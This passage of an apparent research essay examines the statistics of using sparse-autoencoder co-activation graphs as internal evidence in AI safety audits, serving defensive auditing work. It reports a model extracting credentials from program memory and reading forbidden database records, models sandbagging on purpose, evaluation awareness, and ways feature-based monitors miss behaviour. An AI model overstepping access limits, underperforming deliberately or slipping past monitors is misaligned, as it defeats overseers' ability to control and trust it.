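| Claim | Estimand | What co-activation shows | What a conditional graph shows | What is missing |
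|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deception feature is linked to a behaviour feature | how much the second changes when the first changes | the two tend to be active on the same tokens | they remain related given the other recorded features | an intervention on the deception feature |
| No link exists between two features | the largest effect one could have on the other | any correlation was too weak to pass the threshold | any remaining relation was too weak to pass | an upper limit on the effect, on relevant text |
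| Fine-tuning changed the links | the difference between the same effect in two models | the features coincide more or less often than before | their relation given the others is stronger or weaker | a test of the difference, and evidence that the features still mean the same |
| A monitored feature captures all routes to a behaviour | how often the behaviour occurs without the feature | how often the two coincide in the sample | whether other recorded features still predict the behaviour | routes outside the graph, and cases found without the feature's help |

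### A link between a feature and a behaviour

A feature can be active during a behaviour and still reduce it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes an example. In one coding session, the model lacked the credentials it needed and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. An SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading the memory. A co-activation graph built from many such sessions would have a positive edge between that feature and the search for credentials.

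Anthropic then steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token. Strong amplification suppressed the search, often because the model refused to continue. Subtracting the direction also suppressed it, because the model no longer considered reading the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, the unwanted action became more common with moderate amplification and less common with stronger amplification. Neither the sign nor the size of an edge would have predicted these results. A partial correlation would have the same problem, because it also describes activations only in their usual range.

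In another experiment, the correlation matched the effect of intervention. Directions for positive emotions, such as "peaceful", were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless alternatives, and steering the model towards them made destructive actions more common. Anthropic needed the steering experiments to tell these two cases apart. It ran them on earlier versions of the model, so the effects may differ in the released one.

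### How often a reported edge is right

If few neuron pairs are truly linked, a reported edge may be unlikely to be real, even as a purely statistical link. Suppose 0.1% of pairs are linked, and a study uses a 5% significance threshold with 80% power. Among one million pairs, 1,000 are linked, and the test detects 800 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000 pairs, which adds 49,950 false edges. Only 800 of the 50,750 reported edges, or 1.6%, are real.

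If 1% of pairs were linked, 14% of the reported edges would be right. Nobody knows what share of pairs are linked in a language model. If the share were 0.1% and the power stayed the same, a study would need a p-value threshold of about 0.00009 for 90% of its edges to be right.

Naming the safety features in advance reduces the number of tests. An SAE with 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, but only about 818,000 of them include at least one of 50 named features. This lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 6.3 to 5.4 standard errors, which reduces the number of tokens needed to detect a given edge by about 22%. Naming the features does not change the 1.6% figure at a 5% threshold, unless links are more common among those features. The auditor has to choose the features before seeing the graph, because choosing the 50 most connected ones afterwards would require correcting for all 134 million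 pairs.

This step is needed even when the false discovery rate is controlled. A 10% target over 1,000 edges allows 100 false edges on average. If 20 of the 1,000 edges touch a safety feature, all 20 could be among the 100 false ones, and the graph as a whole would still meet the target.

This worst case is unlikely if false edges are spread evenly across all pairs, because the expected number involving one of the 50 named features would then be only 0.6 of the 100. But in the shuffled controls for Gemma 2 27B, false edges were far from evenly spread. Features that rarely fire are especially likely to have large correlations by chance, and many safety features probably fire rarely. An auditor can avoid assuming an even spread by applying the FDR procedure separately to the 818,000 pairs that include a named feature.

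### Claims of absence

Safety assessments often depend on showing that something is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. The arguments for this claim draw on experience with earlier models, the training process and an alignment assessment. A missing edge could support a claim like this only if the study would probably have found the edge had it existed.

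Before collecting data, the auditor can use a power calculation to check whether the planned sample is large enough to detect the weakest link that would matter. Afterwards, the auditor can use an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. The auditor assumes that the link is at least as strong as some limit δ, and concludes that it is weaker only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. This limits the chance of wrongly declaring a link negligible to 5%.

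If two features have a true correlation of zero, an equivalence test needs about (2.93/δ)² independent Gaussian tokens to have an 80% chance of showing that the correlation is within ±δ. That is 3,400 tokens for δ = 0.05 and 86,000 for δ = 0.01. Controlling for the other 16,382 features adds about 16,400 tokens to either figure.

Choosing δ is harder than collecting the tokens, because a small correlation doesn't guarantee a small effect. In an earlier example, raising A by one lowered B by one even though their correlation was exactly zero. So δ works better as a limit on the effect of an intervention, such as how much B changes when the auditor replaces A's activation.

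In a study of circuits, Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that Pythia models copy common and rare tokens by different computations, and they reported how small a difference their test could detect. Depending on the model, it had 80% power only for differences in accuracy of at least 0.013 to 0.026. They also trained small transformers on an artificial task that used two different mechanisms, confirmed the difference by ablation, and checked that their method detected it. An auditor could similarly plant a link of known strength in a small model and check whether the graph includes it.

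An upper limit is also useful when two rare features never fire together. Suppose a deception feature fires on 100 of ten million tokens, and a behaviour feature that normally fires on one token in 10,000 fires on none of those 100. If the deception feature's firings are independent of one another, the 95% upper limit on how often the behaviour feature fires with it is 3%, so the data are compatible with a rate 300 times the normal one.

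Anthropic drew a similar inference from inactive features. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search query that returned the answer from those records. No concerning features were active as it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. The strength of this evidence depends on how often those features are active during deliberate violations.

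### Rare, high-stakes prompts

General text may contain almost no examples of the situations an auditor cares about. If a dangerous situation arises in one document in a million, a sample of 100,000 documents has about a 10% chance of containing an example.

Even when the corpus contains a few relevant examples, a correlation over the whole corpus hides them. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 on 0.01% of tokens and are unrelated on the rest, with the same mean and variance throughout. Their overall correlation is 0.00009. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 970 million independent tokens, even for a single test at the 5% level. On the relevant prompts alone, the same test would need only seven independent tokens.

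Auditors can write prompts that create the dangerous situation, but the model's activations may then reflect that it is a test. Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness, or signs in the model's text or activations that it represents a situation as a test. After excluding scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found these signs in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated behavioural audits, compared with 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions.

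An edge between a deception feature and a behaviour feature could therefore appear in audit prompts because both relate to evaluation awareness. Some of the gap may come from the subject matter instead, since Anthropic notes that high-stakes situations in real use might also produce more of these signs. An auditor could compare test prompts with real prompts of similar content, or repeat the intervention while suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness.

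### Changes after fine-tuning

To determine whether fine-tuning changed an edge, an auditor needs to test the difference in the edge's strength before and after. An edge that appears in only one of the two graphs may not have changed. If each study has 80% power to detect an unchanged edge, two independent studies will disagree about it 32% of the time. With independent samples, detecting a change of a given size takes twice as many tokens per model as detecting an edge of that size. Running both models on the same text usually reduces this number, because part of the sampling error cancels.

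The nodes also have to match between the original and fine-tuned models. An SAE trained on the original model may reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations poorly, while a new SAE may split the same concepts into different features. Firing rates can also change, which alters the correlation between two features even if one's effect on the other stays the same.

Anthropic compared versions of Claude Mythos Preview during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant, and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed. It found no clear relation between a feature's causal effect and how much its activation level had shifted. A co-activation graph could therefore stay the same while the effects changed. Anthropic sometimes had more success with the simpler method of searching the training data for key phrases or commands, which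 turned up examples that had directly reinforced some of the unwanted behaviour.

A changed graph also doesn't imply a changed mechanism. Makou and colleagues found different edges in their circuits for common and rare tokens, but the edges specific to one frequency band also improved performance on the others. To support a claim that fine-tuning changed a mechanism, an auditor would have to make the same intervention in the original and fine-tuned models and compare the effects.

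### All routes to a behaviour

The claim that a monitored feature captures all routes to a behaviour could mean that the feature is active whenever the behaviour occurs, or that suppressing the feature stops the behaviour. Monitoring requires the first, and a safeguard that suppresses the feature requires the second.

A monitor can miss many cases of a behaviour even when the feature it relies on has a strong edge to that behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on 1,000 of a million tokens, and the feature is active on 700 of those and nowhere else, their correlation is 0.84, but the monitor still misses 30% of cases.

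A conditional graph seems better suited to the claim. If the monitored feature were the behaviour's only neighbour, the other recorded features would not help predict the behaviour once the monitored feature's value was known. But this means claiming separately, for every other feature, that it has no edge to the behaviour. The graph also omits anything the SAE fails to reconstruct and any route that bypasses the recorded layer.

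Even if the feature was active in every sampled case, another pathway may take over when someone suppresses it, as GPT-2's backup heads do. The direct test is to hold the feature at zero and search for prompts that still produce the behaviour.

Estimating a monitor's miss rate also requires cases that were found without using the monitor. If the feature is active in all 60 cases in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses is about 5%. If the auditor found the 60 cases by searching for high activation of that feature, those cases provide no information about how many it misses.

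### Wrong labels and split concepts

We have so far assumed that the feature labels are correct. Researchers often get these labels from a language model that reads examples of text on which a feature is active. *SAFER* (2025) studies a reward model, which scores responses during the training of another model. It selects the features whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected responses, asks GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety, and gives the safety label to those with the top rating of 5. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but the label is still a language model's judgement.

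A feature can also respond to a topic rather than to the model's own behavior. When Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception, it had to remove transcripts where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. A co-activation graph built without this filtering might link a deception feature to features for crime novels.

A claim about an edge between two labeled neurons is right only if both labels and the edge are right. If each label has an 80% chance of being right, the edge has a 90% chance, and the errors are independent, the whole claim has a 58% chance.

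A feature that seems to represent a concept can fail to fire on some examples of it, typically because a more specific feature fires instead. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) mention this problem, called feature absorption, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They recommend measuring how many true examples a feature detects and using interventions to check whether absorption explains the ones it misses.

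Splitting a concept across features also weakens its edges. If an SAE divides a rare concept evenly among four features that never fire together, each feature has about half the concept's correlation with a behaviour, and detecting any one of these edges takes about four times as many tokens. To claim that the concept has no link to the behaviour, an auditor would have to test all four features, because a weak link to one doesn't rule out a strong link to the concept.

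### How much depends on the analyst

Two competent auditors could record activations from the same model and estimate different graphs. No study has measured how much this would affect claims based on neuron graphs, but two studies have measured the effect for circuits.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used attribution patching on edges to extract circuits from GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They tested three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and predicting a year later than a given one. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times and extracted a new circuit each time. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The index was about 0.8 when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

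The method's settings could affect which edges it finds more than the sample does. In the task about years, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model, with only three edges in common. The circuits reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%.

Some of the variation is real, because the exact effect of a connection also differs between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of this effect was often about half its average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

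*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines how this instability affects a regulatory statement. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic. Mahale identified seven choices in circuit discovery, took every option from a published implementation, and preregistered the analysis plan. He applied 15,840 combinations to GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, and 7,561 of them gave a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

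Two combinations of the seven choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next (28.5%) to a few components in late layers. Fixing the most influential choice, the metric used to evaluate the circuits, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed more often, at 38.2%, so the method recovers some information.

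The 73.2% probably overstates how much careful auditors would disagree. At some sizes, the circuits were correct on only about 51% of examples, so an auditor could reject them. At 5,000 edges or more, every circuit led to the same statement. Mahale also tested only one model and one task.

These percentages don't carry over to neuron graphs. The correlation between two dense neurons over 100,000 independent tokens has a much smaller sampling error than most of the scores in these studies, and a co-activation graph doesn't require a choice of task or replacement value. But estimating a graph involves other choices, including the units, the corpus, the measure, the penalty and the threshold. Three options for each of seven choices would give 2,187 possible graphs. In earlier simulations, one rule for setting the penalty gave many edges and another gave almost none on the same data. Méloux and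 colleagues argue that any method that averages scores over a limited sample and then applies a cut-off can turn small fluctuations into large structural differences, and this applies to neuron graphs too.

### What recent audits used as internal evidence

Developers have started to include evidence from inside the model in their safety assessments. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experimenting with SAE features, attribution graphs (which trace how features contribute to an output) and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words). In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion, writing that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware" that some reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them.

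Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It flagged a transcript when a chosen feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. An automated pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, and staff reviewed the most concerning groups. The review is essential because many flags will be due to chance. With 100 independent features, a 1% threshold for each would flag about 63% of ordinary transcripts.

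Anthropic also interpreted features that were active together, but only within single episodes. While the model searched for credentials, a feature for persisting after failure was active alongside features for fallback methods and changing approach. Anthropic speculated that the drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. Co-activation statistics could have added a useful check, since two features that are each active in 30% of coding sessions will both be active in 9% of them by chance.

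*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours and includes a tool that comes closer to using co-activation. The tool gives an AI agent the most active SAE features of Llama 3.3 70B on 50 prompts. Another language model scores whether the top features at each token form a coherent cluster, and the tool discards tokens with low scores. This uses the features' joint activity, but the scoring model judges coherence from their descriptions and doesn't estimate how often they fire together.

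In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a blue team tried to detect models trained to deliberately underperform. Features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal tended to appear more often among the top features of two sandbagging models than in the original model. But the activation of one feature examined in detail only weakly followed the amount of sandbagging. The researchers remained "largely divided" on how useful sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would have been to the blue team.

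External reviewers have mostly worked from evidence other than interaction edges. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, using the report, the system card, outside research, its own capability measurements and nonpublic material from Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also for METR, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Reviewers with that level of access could not recompute an edge or test it by intervention.

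None of this evidence came from a co-activation or conditional-independence graph estimated over a body of text. Most of it concerns one developer, so other audits may have used such graphs.

### Edges as leads

A sceptic would leave neuron graphs out of audits, since an auditor who can record activations can often intervene on them too. A large graph with readable labels could also make an audit look more thorough than it is, especially to a reviewer without access to the model.

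Edges could help an auditor choose which pairs to test causally. If 0.1% of the 818,000 named pairs are linked, the test whose edges were right only 1.6% of the time would leave about 41,500 pairs, including 654 of the 818 linked ones. A second test with the same error rates, run on new documents, would raise the share of linked pairs among those remaining to 20% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Edges that come from a shared input would pass both tests, so the auditor would still need to check the remaining pairs by intervention.

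This works only if correlated pairs are more likely than others to be causally related. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri's results suggest that they are in GPT-2 Small. Anthropic's researchers followed a similar order with Claude Mythos Preview, although without a graph. They first looked for features that were active during unwanted actions, then steered the model to find out what those features did.

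Edges can also help find gaps in a monitor. An auditor could collect cases where the behaviour occurred while the monitored feature was inactive, look for features that were unusually active in those cases, and ablate them.

### What a report on an edge should include

Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability needs a common system for auditing findings. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. Their early examples include testing on random or complete data instead of selected cases, running a method on null baselines, and following up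 on correlations with interventions.

They acknowledge the objection that standards could restrict a young field, and answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of quality. The platform doesn't yet have the active users it would depend on. One of their precedents is MIAME, a standard from genetics, the field that developed gene co-expression networks. It specifies the minimum information needed to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment.

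*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that if several explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers should report all of them. It also notes that estimating uncertainty by resampling can reuse stored activations, so it need not take much compute even for large models. Mahale proposes that anyone who files an explanation with a regulator should list the reasonable ways of doing the analysis and report what share of them support the explanation. At a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% of those analyses would have to support it.

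For an edge to count as evidence in an audit, a report would have to state:

- the claim, its estimand, and whether the auditor chose the features before seeing the graph
- the model version, the layer, the SAE, the corpus and the effective sample size
- how often each feature fired, and how often they fired together
- how the auditor checked the labels, including how many true examples each feature missed
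- the strength of the edge with a confidence interval or, for a missing edge, the strongest link the data could not rule out
- how many pairs the auditor tested, and the false discovery rate among the pairs that matter to the claim
- which control the edge exceeded, and how many reasonable alternative analyses also found it
- what happened when the auditor changed the first feature, on which prompts and with what replacement value.

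A claim that met these requirements might read, "On 2,000 prompts in which the model could profit from misleading a user, replacing feature A's activation with its average lowered feature B's activation by 0.3 standard deviations (95% interval 0.2 to 0.4)." This is much narrower than the claim that a deception feature is linked to a behaviour, but a second auditor with access to the model could repeat the test.
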